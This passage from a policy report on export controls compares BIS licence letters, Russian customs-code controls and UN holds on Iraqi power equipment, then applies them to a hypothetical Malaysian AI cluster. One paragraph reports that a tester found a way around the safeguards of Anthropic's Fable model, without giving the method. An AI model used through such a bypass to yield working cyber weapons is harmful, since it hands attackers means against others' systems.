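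Commerce does not appear to have announced how or when the suspension ended. The settlement that lifted the restrictions on ethane may also have lifted those on nuclear equipment, but the only evidence for this is the shared timing.

### Anthropic's models, June 2026

Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026. The letter covered Mythos 5, a model with advanced abilities to find and exploit software flaws, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to obtain an individually validated licence, which covers specified transactions, before providing either model to a foreign person. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

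The requirement applied in every country, and to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

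The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. A tester, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method gave users something like a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both accounts and considers the facts murky. Kessler later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but the letter did not include that evaluation.

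Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is § 744.22, the section on military intelligence, which BIS added in 2021 as ECRA directed. The second is ECRA's own power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 concerns a limited group of countries, including China and Russia, so it cannot easily support a requirement that also covered a user in Canada. The interim-control power has no such list, so it may have been included to cover users in other countries.

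A more basic objection was that using a model over the internet might not be an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model stays on the company's computers. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat each answer as a release of the model's technology.

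Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued in a federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled. It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers. The company dropped the case once it regained access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court did not settle the question.

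The government lifted the requirement in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. He withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

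### What the cases have in common

| | Ethane | Nuclear equipment | Mythos and Fable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Letters to two companies | Suspended licences | Letter to one company |
| Controlled beforehand? | No | Yes | No |
| Whom it affected | Buyers in China; Chinese military users elsewhere | Chinese nuclear power plants | Every foreign person; in practice, every user |
| Stated reason | Risk of military use | Review of strategic exports | Law on military intelligence cited, without details |
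| Duration | 40 days for Enterprise, 29 for Energy Transfer | No announced end | 18 days, partly lifted after 14 |
| Other side in the bargaining | China | Probably China | Anthropic |

The clearest advantage of these letters is speed. A new rule can take months to write, even when the agency skips public comment, while the letters to Enterprise and Anthropic took only an afternoon to change what the companies could lawfully sell. Because the letters took effect so quickly, neither company had a chance to correct mistakes first. BIS dropped butane within days, which suggests that someone pointed out a problem with including it.

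The government had better evidence in the Anthropic case than in the ethane case. Mayer Brown thinks the concern about foreign intelligence services was grounded in public information about the models, even though the company did not receive the details. For ethane, BIS had a general finding about an entire country. BIS treated ethane as an unacceptable military risk in May and an acceptable one in July, which is hard to explain unless the trade dispute was the main reason for the change. Bloomberg's *US Allows Ethane Cargoes to Sail to China But Not Discharge* (2025) described the curbs as leverage in trade negotiations.

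Anthropic's concessions at least concerned the risk that had prompted the letter. BIS could likewise withdraw a letter on power equipment once a developer accepted inspections or replaced a prohibited tenant. But it could also withdraw the letter in exchange for rare earths, in which case the cluster would receive its turbines without becoming any safer. A developer who expected that outcome might wait. Large turbines can take years to arrive, so a six-week requirement would barely affect the site unless it covered the delivery date.

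### The case against letters and the government's reasons

Secrecy is the most common complaint. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of open rules that applied equally to everyone. Meanwhile, by mid-July 2026 BIS had not added a party to the Entity List, its public blacklist, since October 2025. S&P Global cites figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, showing that this was the longest gap since 2008.

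Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the Anthropic shutdown on the lack of proportionate remedies and a standard process for evaluating AI risks. Turbine makers have the same problem. Without access to BIS's earlier letters, a company cannot tell which facts made a customer unacceptable, so it cannot adjust its own checks before it receives a letter itself.

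Unequal treatment also matters more for some goods than for others. Ethane exporters could not easily lose the Chinese market to each other, because both received a letter within two weeks. A turbine buyer can choose among manufacturers in several countries, so a letter to one American company might only move the order to a German or Japanese one. *Trump-supporter CEO calls out administration's ethane export ban to China* (Blum, 2025) quotes a related complaint about the ethane requirement from Jim Teague, Enterprise's co-chief executive, who said that such actions "rarely hurt the intended target and often backfire". He was speaking for a company that had lost sales, but a foreign customer who has seen cargoes held at the dock does have a reason to look for another supplier.

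The government's first argument for letters is urgency. By Sacks's account of Fable, people could already use a dangerous product that the company had refused to withdraw, so BIS would have had no time to write a rule. A letter can also be narrower than a rule, since it can stop one suspicious order without affecting other exporters. BIS can base a letter on intelligence that the government does not want to publish. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation necessarily meant more national security.

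Kessler also acknowledged that the letter had a wider purpose. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next AI developer cooperate, he answered that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models. In June, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had already held back the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A letter to one turbine maker might similarly persuade others to call BIS before accepting a large order, although foreign makers would have less reason to.

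### A letter to a turbine maker

Suppose the Chinese internet company decides to power its 100-megawatt cluster in China with four gas turbines from an American manufacturer. Assume that the cluster counts as a supercomputer under § 744.23 and that BIS wants to stop the sale. In plain words, its letter might read:

> You now need a licence to export, reexport or transfer the following items if the company named below is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user, or if the items are for the site named below: gas turbines of more than 5,000 kilowatts, generating sets that contain them, their control systems and spare parts, and technology for installing or repairing them. We have determined that these items pose an unacceptable risk of use in operating a supercomputer in China, a purpose restricted by § 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations. This requirement takes effect when you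 receive this letter and lasts until we change or withdraw it. It applies to orders you have accepted but not yet shipped. It does not apply to your other customers in China.

The letter names generating sets as well as turbines because customs officers classify a turbine already mounted with its generator under a different tariff heading. A letter that copied the ethane method and used only the turbine code could miss the machines the site had ordered. The letter also names the site as well as the company because a building contractor or a new subsidiary might place the order. Covering spare parts and repair technology would let BIS keep some control over turbines that arrived before it learned of the cluster.

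The letter's weakest legal point is the phrase "use in operating a supercomputer", because the manufacturer could raise the same objection as a transformer maker. BIS would have a good answer if the turbines stood beside the data halls and supplied nothing else. Its case would be much weaker if the turbines fed an industrial park or the public grid, because the computers might use only a small part of the electricity. BIS would therefore want the site's electrical drawings before it signed the letter, and the manufacturer is one of the few companies likely to have them.

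BIS could avoid that argument by using the military section instead, as it did for ethane, but it would then have to find an unacceptable risk of military use at a commercial data centre. It could quickly adapt the wording of the ethane letters. However, a turbine maker facing the loss of a large order might be more willing than the ethane exporters to ask a court whether such a general finding was enough.

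## Power equipment for Russia: control by customs code

To write a letter like this one, BIS must link a particular buyer or site to a restricted purpose. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and the EU restricted ordinary industrial goods without needing such a link. They listed the goods by customs code and restricted every shipment to Russia under those codes, whether for military or civilian use.

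A customs code is the number an exporter declares to identify the type of goods it is shipping. Most countries use the Harmonized System, in which two digits identify a chapter, four a heading and six a type of product. Countries can add further digits, but American codes match the international ones through the sixth digit, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Russia Export Controls, Clarifications* (2024). A liquid-filled transformer of more than 10 MVA is therefore classified under 8504.23 in both the United States and Germany.

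### From 205 codes to whole chapters

The American list is supplement no. 4 to part 746 of the EAR, which BIS created in March 2022. BIS pointed out that the new prohibition had no knowledge requirement, unlike its older control on oil and gas equipment for Russia. In May it added 205 six-digit customs codes. The law firm Steptoe notes that the licence requirement applied regardless of industry, end use or end user. At that stage, the description beside each code decided whether an item needed a licence, according to International Trade Insights' *BIS Expands List of Items Subject to EAR Russia Industry Sector Sanctions* (2022). The codes themselves only helped exporters fill in their declarations.

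A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2023) added another 1,224 codes, so that the controls covered all of chapters 84, 85 and 90 of the Harmonized System (machinery, electrical equipment and instruments). All the main power and cooling equipment for a 100-megawatt site falls under chapter 84 or 85, so the American controls have covered it since 19 May 2023 at the latest. The table gives the usual codes, although a particular model can have a different one.

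| Equipment | Usual code | What the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine | 8411.82 | Gas turbines over 5,000 kW, except turbojets and turboprops |
| Turbine mounted with its generator | 8502.39 | Generating sets not named elsewhere in the heading |
| Main transformer | 8504.23 | Liquid-filled transformers over 10 MVA |
| Local transformer, liquid-filled | 8504.22 | The same type, from 0.65 to 10 MVA |
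| Switchgear panels | 8537.20 | Panels and cabinets for more than 1,000 volts |
| Diesel generator | 8502.13 | Diesel sets over 375 kVA |
| Chiller | 8418.69 | Refrigerating equipment not named elsewhere in the heading |

The change took effect almost at once. Goods already in transit to a port of export on 19 May could continue under the old rules if they arrived by 20 June. This allowance did not cover a transformer still being built for a Russian customer.

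In June 2024 BIS added 522 more codes, so that the controls covered 18 more chapters in full. BIS said this would make it harder for exporters to evade the controls by declaring a controlled machine under an uncontrolled code. Controlling whole chapters also avoids the need to name each related product. The letter to the turbine maker had to name generating sets as well as turbines, whereas both need a licence under the Russian controls.

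The chiller needs a licence for a different reason, its entry on the Commerce Control List (1B999). eCFR's *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus*, the text of § 746.8 as of July 2026, requires a licence for anything with an entry on that list. Supplement no. 4 covers goods without one.

BIS has also used customs codes to control some EAR99 goods going to Iran, under a BIS rule of February 2023.

### One turbine in two legal systems

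An American manufacturer that wants to sell a 40-megawatt gas turbine to Russia will find its customs code, 8411.82, in supplement no. 4 of the EAR. In 2023 the code was in supplement no. 5 too, the list of "luxury goods". Exporters also needed a licence to sell goods on that list to certain Russian and Belarusian oligarchs and "malign actors" anywhere in the world.

BIS reviews applications for Russia under a policy of denial but considers some case by case, including those for goods needed for health and safety, goods that meet humanitarian needs, and sales to the Russian subsidiaries of American and allied companies. In these cases it considers whether the transaction would benefit the Russian or Belarusian government or defence sector. A supplier of backup generators to a Russian hospital would have some chance of a licence. The purpose of the sale matters again when BIS reviews the application,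 but the exporter has to apply and make its case before shipping.

If the turbine came from a German factory, the relevant law would be the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2014), which is separate from the Dual-Use Regulation and applies regardless of the purposes in Article 4. Since 2014 it has prohibited exports of listed dual-use goods for Russia's military sector, and the ban now also covers civilian users, with very limited exemptions (European Commission, 2023). An ordinary turbine is not on the dual-use list, so the relevant provision is Article 3k, which the Council added in April 2022. It prohibits sales to Russia of the industrial goods named in Annex XXIII, unless an exemption applies or a national authority grants a permit.

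The German seller must check whether the turbine's customs code is in the version of Annex XXIII in force on the day of shipment. If it is, the ban applies whatever the turbine would power. The EU adds two digits to the six-digit international code, and a 40-megawatt turbine falls under 8411 82 60, which covers machines between 20 and 50 megawatts. The extra digits would let the EU restrict only turbines in that range.

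The first four digits of a customs code don't determine whether the EU restricts a turbine as an aviation good. In February 2023 the Council of the EU's *Annex IV* (2023) extended a separate list of aviation goods, Annex XI, to turbojets, turboprops and their parts, under codes that all begin with 8411. The aircraft engine from which the LM6000 derives would fall under that entry, but the power-station version would not. The American list covers every code in chapter 84, so it includes both.

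Under the EAR, a German transformer can be subject to American law if it contains enough controlled American parts. For exports to Russia from countries with similar controls, BIS does not count ordinary EAR99 parts towards that threshold, so whether the transformer can be exported depends largely on European law.

### What a customs officer can check

For a direct shipment to Russia, a customs officer can apply this kind of control with the export declaration and the list of codes. The officer does not have to work out what a transformer will power. A product's capacity also matters less once the list covers a whole chapter. Mondaq's *Everything but the Kitchen Sink and Maybe That Too*, a law firm's comment on the 2023 rule, gives the example of ventilation equipment, whose exporters no longer had to check whether it reached a certain size or power.

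The government also doesn't have to prove what the seller knew. If the Ohio factory shipped its transformers to Moscow without a licence, it would be liable even if it believed they were for a children's hospital. Under the weapons sections of part 744, the same belief could be a complete defence.

This advantage is smaller when the goods pass through another country. If the declaration names a buyer in Kazakhstan, the code and destination give the officer no reason to stop the transformer. The government then needs evidence that Russia is the real destination, and a case against the seller may again depend on what the seller knew.

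The EU had already tried to control energy equipment by where it would be used. In December 2014 it broadened its ban on supplying such equipment to Crimea, which Russia had annexed. The Council of the EU (2014) specified that the place of use should be judged from objective evidence, such as the shipment's destination and delivery postcodes. Siemens gas turbines sold for a power station in southern Russia still turned up in Crimea in 2017.

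### Civil users and a single building

The controls harm civil users, such as a bakery that can no longer replace its switchgear. In Russia's case, this harm was partly intentional. BIS wrote in 2023 that it wanted to undermine the Russian and Belarusian industrial bases and increase the economic impact of its controls.

The United States has no such aim in Malaysia. Suppose American factories sent 50 transformers of more than 10 MVA there each year, and two were for an unauthorized cluster. A licence requirement for code 8504.23 would also cover the other 48, and the code would not help BIS tell which two to refuse. BIS would still have to find out who would use the building each transformer was for. The requirement would at least give BIS the order and the buyer's name before export, which it would not otherwise have.

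The number of applications could also be much larger than for Russia. BIS forecast only 125 more a year from the 1,224 codes it added to supplement no. 4 in 2023, or about one for every ten codes. A low number is plausible when most trade has already stopped and applicants expect a refusal. Malaysian buyers, by contrast, would still want transformers, and most of their suppliers would expect to get a licence.

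The older American control on oil and gas equipment is a better model for a single site, because it depends on both the goods' customs codes and their end use. BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 746* includes codes for ordinary goods such as pumps, steel pipe and gas containers. A seller needs a licence if it knows that these goods will be used, directly or indirectly, to explore for or produce oil or gas in Russian deep water, Arctic waters or shale, or if it is "unable to determine" whether they will be.

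That last condition would matter a great deal for transformers. Under an ordinary knowledge test, a manufacturer that can't find out who will rent a data centre can usually ship if it has seen no red flags. Under the oil and gas test, it would need a licence because it couldn't find out. Manufacturers would no longer benefit from asking few questions. But while an oil company usually knows whether it is drilling in the Arctic when it orders a pump, many honest developers order transformers before they have tenants, and the test would affect them too.

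### A promise not to re-export

The EU has also tried to address shipments through other countries. Since 20 March 2024, Article 12g of its Russia regulation has required exporters of certain goods to contractually prohibit their customers from re-exporting them to Russia or for use there. The Council of the EU's text exempts sales to partner countries, which include the United States and Japan. It also exempted contracts signed before 19 December 2023 until 20 December 2024 or their expiry date, whichever came first.

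The contract must contain adequate remedies for a breach, such as a penalty or a right to end the agreement. The European Commission (2024) advises exporters not to sell the goods to a buyer outside the EU who refuses the clause. The Commission's model wording, reproduced in National Law Review's *EUxterritoriality*, covers indirect re-export as well as direct sales to Russia. The buyer must also use its best efforts to prevent others further down the supply chain from defeating the clause.

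Most power equipment falls outside the Article 12g duty, which applies to aviation goods, jet fuel, firearms and "common high priority items". The Commission describes these items as goods found on the battlefield in Ukraine or critical to Russian military systems. Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Russia Sanctions* puts the number of codes on that list at about fifty, mostly for electronics, bearings, optics and machine tools. Being listed in the industrial annex does not by itself bring goods under Article 12g. An EU company that sells a turboprop engine to a buyer in Kazakhstan must include the clause, because the engine is in the aviation annex. The February 2023 entry for engines would not require the clause for a power-station turbine, although the manufacturer could include it voluntarily.

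A contract clause can bind a buyer outside the EU's jurisdiction, but only the seller can enforce it, and only after discovering a breach. By then, a trading company set up for one order may have no assets. The clause might work better for a turbine than for a microchip, because the turbine's owner will need parts and specialist repairs for years, and the manufacturer can refuse to supply them.

Under a ban on re-export, the developer of the Malaysian data centre could keep the transformers out of China and still rent the chips they power to a Chinese military laboratory. A useful clause would have to restrict who could use the computing power and bind anyone who later bought the building.

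### How much still reached Russia

Official documents show that some goods got around these controls, but they don't show how much power equipment did. In July 2025 the European Commission said that the EU's due-diligence rule for common high priority items and certain other sensitive goods was a response to re-export. A year later, the EU banned transactions with a Kyrgyz bank and three other non-Russian banks that it accused of helping to circumvent sanctions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up Russian sanctions as largest listings package targets crypto*. The banks could have been handling payments for almost anything, so the ban is weak evidence about transformers.

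Because the countries share six-digit codes, trade statistics could give a better answer. A researcher could compare exports of 8504.23 to Russia before and after the controls, and look for unusual increases in exports to its neighbours and in China's exports to Russia. Suppose, for illustration, that countries applying the controls had cut their annual sales of these transformers to Russia by 90%, from $100 million to $10 million. If their annual sales to Russia's neighbours had risen by $20 million, and China's sales to Russia by $50 million, Russia could still be getting up to $80 million of transformers a year.

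Some of the increase in neighbouring countries might be for their own grids, which would make the true figure lower. But if Chinese transformers cost a third less than Western ones of the same capacity, $50 million would buy as much capacity as $75 million did before. Russia could then be getting slightly more transformer capacity than before the controls, even though direct sales from the countries applying them have almost stopped.

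## Power equipment for Iraq under United Nations sanctions, 1996 to 2003

The United Nations controls on Iraq depended on what each piece of equipment was for, whereas the Russian controls apply to a transformer whatever it will power. UN members reviewed the Iraqi government's contracts for civil power equipment and could block any that they thought might help the army or a weapons programme.

The UN embargoed nearly all trade with Iraq after the country invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The oil-for-food programme, which began in December 1996, let Iraq sell oil and spend part of the proceeds on food, medicine and repairs to public services. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, put the oil sales from 1997 to 2002 at more than $67 billion.

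### How a transformer reached Iraq

If the Ohio factory had sold its two 120 MVA transformers to Iraq's electricity authority in 1999, it would have applied for approval through the American mission to the UN. Customs experts at the Office of the Iraq Programme, the UN department that ran the scheme, would have checked the papers and sent them to the sanctions committee, where every Security Council member had a seat. Any member could place a hold, which stopped the contract until that member lifted the hold. The United States placed most of the holds.

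If nobody objected, Iraq's central bank asked for a letter of credit, which the UN funded from an account holding the oil revenue. The factory received its money only after independent inspectors confirmed that the transformers were in Iraq. UN observers could later visit the substation to check whether the units were there.

Committee members could put a contract on hold without giving a useful explanation. In 1998 the Secretary-General recommended that members explain each hold in writing within 24 hours, but the committee had not fully agreed to this by 2000, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (2000). Members usually said that the goods might have a military use or that the application lacked technical details. Delay could also end a sale that the committee eventually approved, since some suppliers of oil equipment refused to deliver at the old price once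 their contracts came off hold.

### Half a billion dollars of electricity contracts

By 31 January 2000, Iraq had submitted electricity contracts worth about $1.35 billion. The committee had approved $526 million and had $488 million (36%) on hold. Only $241 million of equipment had arrived. Three months later, $495 million was on hold, according to a second report by the United Nations (2000).

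That report named some of the projects affected. Holds on two contracts were delaying repairs at the Nassiriya power plant and could cause the loss of up to 840 megawatts that summer. Other holds were delaying new generating units with a capacity of 426 megawatts. At the port of Umm Qasr, the committee released a dredger but kept the port's generators on hold. Some large equipment did reach Iraq. Engineers at the Mussaib power plant installed a 400 MVA transformer, more than three times the size of the Ohio factory's units, but contracts for equipment related to the plant's turbines were still on hold.

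The Mussaib case shows why the value of the held contracts understates the effect of the holds. A power station needs all of its main parts, so a hold on a control system can idle a turbine worth many times more. In September 2000 the Secretary-General wrote that 25% of electricity contracts were on hold and that these covered "the most critical components and spare parts", leaving much of the delivered equipment inoperable. A summary circulated by CASI, a British group that campaigned against the sanctions, quotes the UN's wording.

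The clearest evidence about what worried the committee comes from Iraq's three northern Kurdish governorates, where UN agencies bought and installed the equipment themselves. By January 2000 the agencies had approval for about $161 million of electrical equipment, including generators and parts for hydroelectric plants, and none of their electricity contracts was on hold. The same pattern held across all types of goods. In July 2001, about $14 was on hold for every $100 approved in Baghdad's part of the programme, compared with less than two cents in the north, according to figures Sevan (2001) gave the committee in *Statement by Benon V. Sevan*. The north did not order exactly the same goods, but the difference in holds is so large that the buyer's identity must have mattered more than the type of equipment.

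Holds grew quickly after that. By 15 February 2002 they covered $5.32 billion of goods of all kinds, about 14% of everything Baghdad had applied for. In *Statement by Benon V. Sevan* (2002), the head of the programme told the Security Council that suppliers had answered the questions about $1.86 billion of these contracts more than 60 days earlier and had heard nothing back. Iraqi ministries complained to him that each answer led to another question. Sevan and the ministries both had an interest in blaming the committee, but its members could easily have checked his claim about the unanswered applications.

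### What the observers could verify

By early 2000, UN specialists had made 917 observations in the electricity sector. They checked how much equipment had reached each site and whether it matched the purchase order. The United Nations reported that 96% of the delivered equipment, by value, was installed, the highest rate in the programme. Deliveries totalled $241 million, so about $10 million of equipment was not installed.

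This is good evidence that Iraq was not diverting much power equipment. A large transformer weighs hundreds of tonnes and needs a foundation and high-voltage connections, so it is hard to move between inspections. The uninstalled goods are not evidence of diversion, because some may have been waiting for parts that were on hold and others may have been faulty. Sevan said that many defective items were sitting in warehouses because the UN's rules did not let Iraq demand performance bonds or withhold payment until it had tested the goods.

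But an installed transformer may not be working, and the observers did not check who used the electricity. Once a transformer was connected to the national grid, it could supply a hospital and a weapons factory at the same time. An inspector at the Malaysian data centre could likewise find the transformer easily, but the tenants using its power would not be in the building.

Access was also limited. In early 2002 Sevan asked Iraqi ministers to lift limits on the number and frequency of visits, provide escorts on time and stop the escorts from interfering. He named electricity as one of the sectors with difficulties. The ministers promised to cooperate, but the record for those years is less reliable than the 96% figure suggests.

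The committee sometimes allowed a sale under UN monitoring instead of refusing it. In October 1999 a member placed a hold on a blood gas analyser, a hospital machine, because of its possible military use. The member lifted the hold nine months later on condition that UN observers check and report on how the machine was used. Iraq's central bank never requested the letter of credit, so the hospital did not get the machine. An analyser is much smaller than a turbine, but the case shows that monitoring could settle a dispute about a dual-use good, and that approval did not guarantee delivery.

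### A list instead of a general review

The UN first loosened the system by listing goods that did not need the committee's review, starting with food, medicine and similar supplies in March 2000. In May 2001 the committee added 100 electricity items, which the Office of the Iraq Programme could approve by itself, according to UN News' *Iraq sanctions committee designates electricity-related items for quick approval* (2001). Goods not on these lists still went to the committee.

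The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1409 (2002)* reversed this from 30 May 2002. It adopted a Goods Review List of items with possible military uses, which ran to 300 pages, according to *Security Council Revises Iraqi Sanctions List*, an American government summary. Weapons inspectors from the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency checked each contract against the list. If they found no listed goods, the Office of the Iraq Programme approved the contract, and no committee member could put it on hold. Otherwise, the committee decided. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) notes that the new rules also allowed one objectionable item to be separated from the rest of a shipment, which mattered for power stations, whose contracts could contain hundreds of parts.

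The inspectors also re-examined the contracts already on hold. The table uses figures from the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Weekly Update* (2002), published when that review was complete. The right-hand column is the Office's totals minus its backlog figures, so it is correct only if the totals include the whole backlog.

| Result by 25 October 2002 | Contracts formerly on hold | Other contracts |
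|---|---|---|
| No listed goods; approved | $1.08 billion (23%) | $1.29 billion (88%) |
| More technical information needed | $3.39 billion (72%) | $0.17 billion (12%) |
| Listed goods found | $0.22 billion (5%) | $0.01 billion (1%) |

Most of the backlog therefore remained uncleared. The inspectors found listed goods in only 5% of it, but they needed more information from suppliers before they could clear nearly three-quarters. Other contracts fared far better, perhaps because their suppliers knew what the inspectors would ask. The backlog also contained the cases that had already caused trouble, which may also explain the difference. Listed goods were hardly more likely to be approved under the new system than under the old one. Inspectors found them in contracts worth $232 million, of which the committee had approved only $2.2 million.

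The change helped clear an $80 million contract for two gas turbines at the Dibis power plant, which the committee had placed on hold in December 2000. Under the new procedure, the supplier provided the missing technical information, reviewers found no listed goods, and the Office approved the contract in October 2002. The turbines were meant to supply the northern governorates of Erbil and Sulaymaniyah, which makes the 22-month delay look particularly wasteful, though the supplier might have cleared the hold sooner by providing the information earlier.

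By 22 November 2002, the UN Office of the Iraq Programme (2002) had approved 873 formerly held contracts worth about $1.26 billion. But many approved contracts could not go ahead because the programme was running out of money. In October, $640 million of approved electricity contracts had no funds, more than the committee had on hold in early 2000. After the March 2003 invasion, officials sorted through the remaining contracts and chose $297 million of electricity goods for emergency shipment, according to a later notice from the office.

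### Blackouts and their causes

An official survey in August and September 1999 put Iraq's power shortage at 2,300 megawatts. Most consumers lost power for between 9 and 18 hours a day. In the spring of 2000 the system could meet about half of demand. Cuts averaged 12 hours a day in most of the centre and south, compared with four hours in Baghdad.

The power cuts harmed people who had no connection with any weapons programme. UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, found that new supplies had slightly improved water treatment plants in four governorates, but long power cuts had cancelled out the gains. The finding directly links power cuts to unsafe water, but it cannot be used to count the illnesses or deaths caused by the holds, because old pipes and drought also affected the water.

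A rough calculation suggests that the holds could account for a large share of the blackouts, but probably not all of them. The two delays that the UN named in spring 2000, at Nassiriya and the new generating units, add up to 1,266 megawatts, or 55% of the shortage measured the previous year. The Nassiriya figure was a maximum, but other held contracts would have added some capacity.

American-led forces bombed Iraq's power system in 1991, and the embargo then kept out most spare parts for nearly six years. The UN considered the repairs too large for the programme to pay for, even without holds. A severe drought also cut hydroelectric output by 81%. The north had no electricity holds but was still desperately short of power, and in early 2000 its two main dams supplied less than an hour of electricity a day. It is an imperfect comparison with the rest of Iraq, since most of the north was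 cut off from the national grid and depended on those dams.

The Iraqi government raised the power sector's allocation of oil money from $35.5 million in the programme's third six-month phase to $564 million in the sixth, while health received much less than the UN had recommended. But the government was slow to use the approvals it had. In June 2001 it had yet to request letters of credit for $1.15 billion of approved goods of all kinds, which had waited 73 days on average. It also suspended oil exports for 30 days in 2002, losing over $1.2 billion, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (2002). The committee was also partly responsible for the later lack of funds. Amid reports that Iraq was demanding illegal surcharges, it had begun to set oil prices after the sale, which drove buyers away.

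Conditions improved before the new list could have had much effect. In 2002 the centre and south had 900 megawatts more power than the year before, and Baghdad had no planned outages during the summer peak. Turbines and large transformers take many months to build and install, so most of the new equipment must have come from contracts approved under the old system. Better rainfall may also have helped. Acute malnutrition among young children in the centre and south fell from 11% in 1996 to 5.4% in 2002, while the value of goods on hold climbed into the billions. Better food supplies probably explain much of that fall, but the fall still makes it hard to treat the holds as the main influence on civilian welfare.

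### One embargoed country and many private buyers

The committee's greatest advantage was its control of the money. Sevan told the Security Council that computers the committee had put on hold were for sale in Baghdad's shops, and that trucks stopped for the UN's inspectors only because suppliers would otherwise not be paid. He thought Iraq could get any item by other routes. That seems doubtful for heavy equipment, since the Dibis contract was still pending after 22 months. A private developer in Malaysia would pay with its own money, so no committee could stop a sale by withholding the funds.

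The embargo also bound every country. If a member placed a hold on the Ohio factory's transformers, Iraq could not legally order the same units from Germany or Japan, whereas a Malaysian developer refused an American licence could. The Iraqi government was also a single buyer and had to submit a purchasing plan for each phase, but data-centre developers order through many companies and have no duty to report their purchases to the UN.

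The UN's task was harder in one respect, because power equipment for Iraq supplied a national grid and a mistaken refusal could leave a city without clean water. Refusing a transformer built for a private data centre would usually harm only the developer and its customers, since the transformer serves mainly that site. But the committee knew which country it was worried about before an application arrived, and the embargo let it stop every order while it decided.

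## Tracing the orders for one 100-megawatt cluster

Each order for a private data centre falls under the export law of the country that ships the goods, and sometimes under American law as well. No sanctions committee reviews the purchases. The cluster, prices and delivery times in this example are hypothetical, but the law is that of early December 2026.

### The site and its suppliers

A Malaysian company is building a data centre for 70,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100. Each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, for a total of 98 megawatts. A Chinese internet company will rent all the chips to train and sell commercial AI models. Together the chips provide about 1.1 billion TPP, 92 times the threshold in the remote-access rule of November 2026, so a supplier who knows about the tenant needs an American licence to ship them. The operator obtained the chips without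 a licence. A licence was unlikely to be granted anyway, because BIS's policy in the Federal Register of January 2026 presumes denial for Chinese-headquartered users outside China.

At an assumed $25,000 each, the chips cost $1.75 billion. That is realistic for the region, since Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

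The grid can supply only 60 megawatts for the first few years, so the operator orders a 40-megawatt gas turbine from an American factory. It buys two 120 MVA main transformers, one from Germany and one from China. Either can carry the full load, so a single late delivery can't delay the whole site. The 16 chillers are an American brand assembled in Japan. Neither the operator nor the tenant is on the Entity List at first, and nobody involved has a known connection to weapons or the military.

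A contractor might place the orders instead of the operator, or the national utility might buy the main transformers for its own substation. The equipment may also arrive before anyone has ordered any chips.

An order from a contractor could look especially harmless in Malaysia. *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (The Business Times, 2026) cites analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank, who said the builders they follow work mainly for American companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A turbine maker that received an order from one of those builders might reasonably expect the site to be for an American company.

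### The turbine from the United States

The EAR's section on BIS's jurisdiction covers American goods wherever they are, so American law would still apply if a dealer in Singapore bought the turbine and resold it to the site. In a direct sale the manufacturer is the exporter and would normally apply for any licence.

An ordinary power-station turbine's classification allows it to be exported to Malaysia without a licence, and none of the end-use controls changes that. The weapons sections require a link to a weapon, the supercomputer section applies to supercomputers in China and the other Country Group D:5 countries, and the remote-access rule covers only computing items. The manufacturer could therefore ship the turbine lawfully even if it had read the tenant's rental contract and knew that every chip in the building lacked a licence.

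In practice the manufacturer would rarely know so much. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December that "we do not even know who is importing these chips". The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked Washington for a list of the buyers. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), says a data-centre operator that provides only the building and its power may not be able to see who ultimately uses the computers. Most operators also have confidentiality agreements with their clients. If BIS did restrict turbines for unauthorized clusters, a rule that depends on what the manufacturer knows would therefore miss many of them.

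### American parts in the German transformer

The German manufacturer has to consider Article 4 first, but a commercial cluster doesn't serve any of the purposes that article covers, even if the Chinese company buys the transformer itself.

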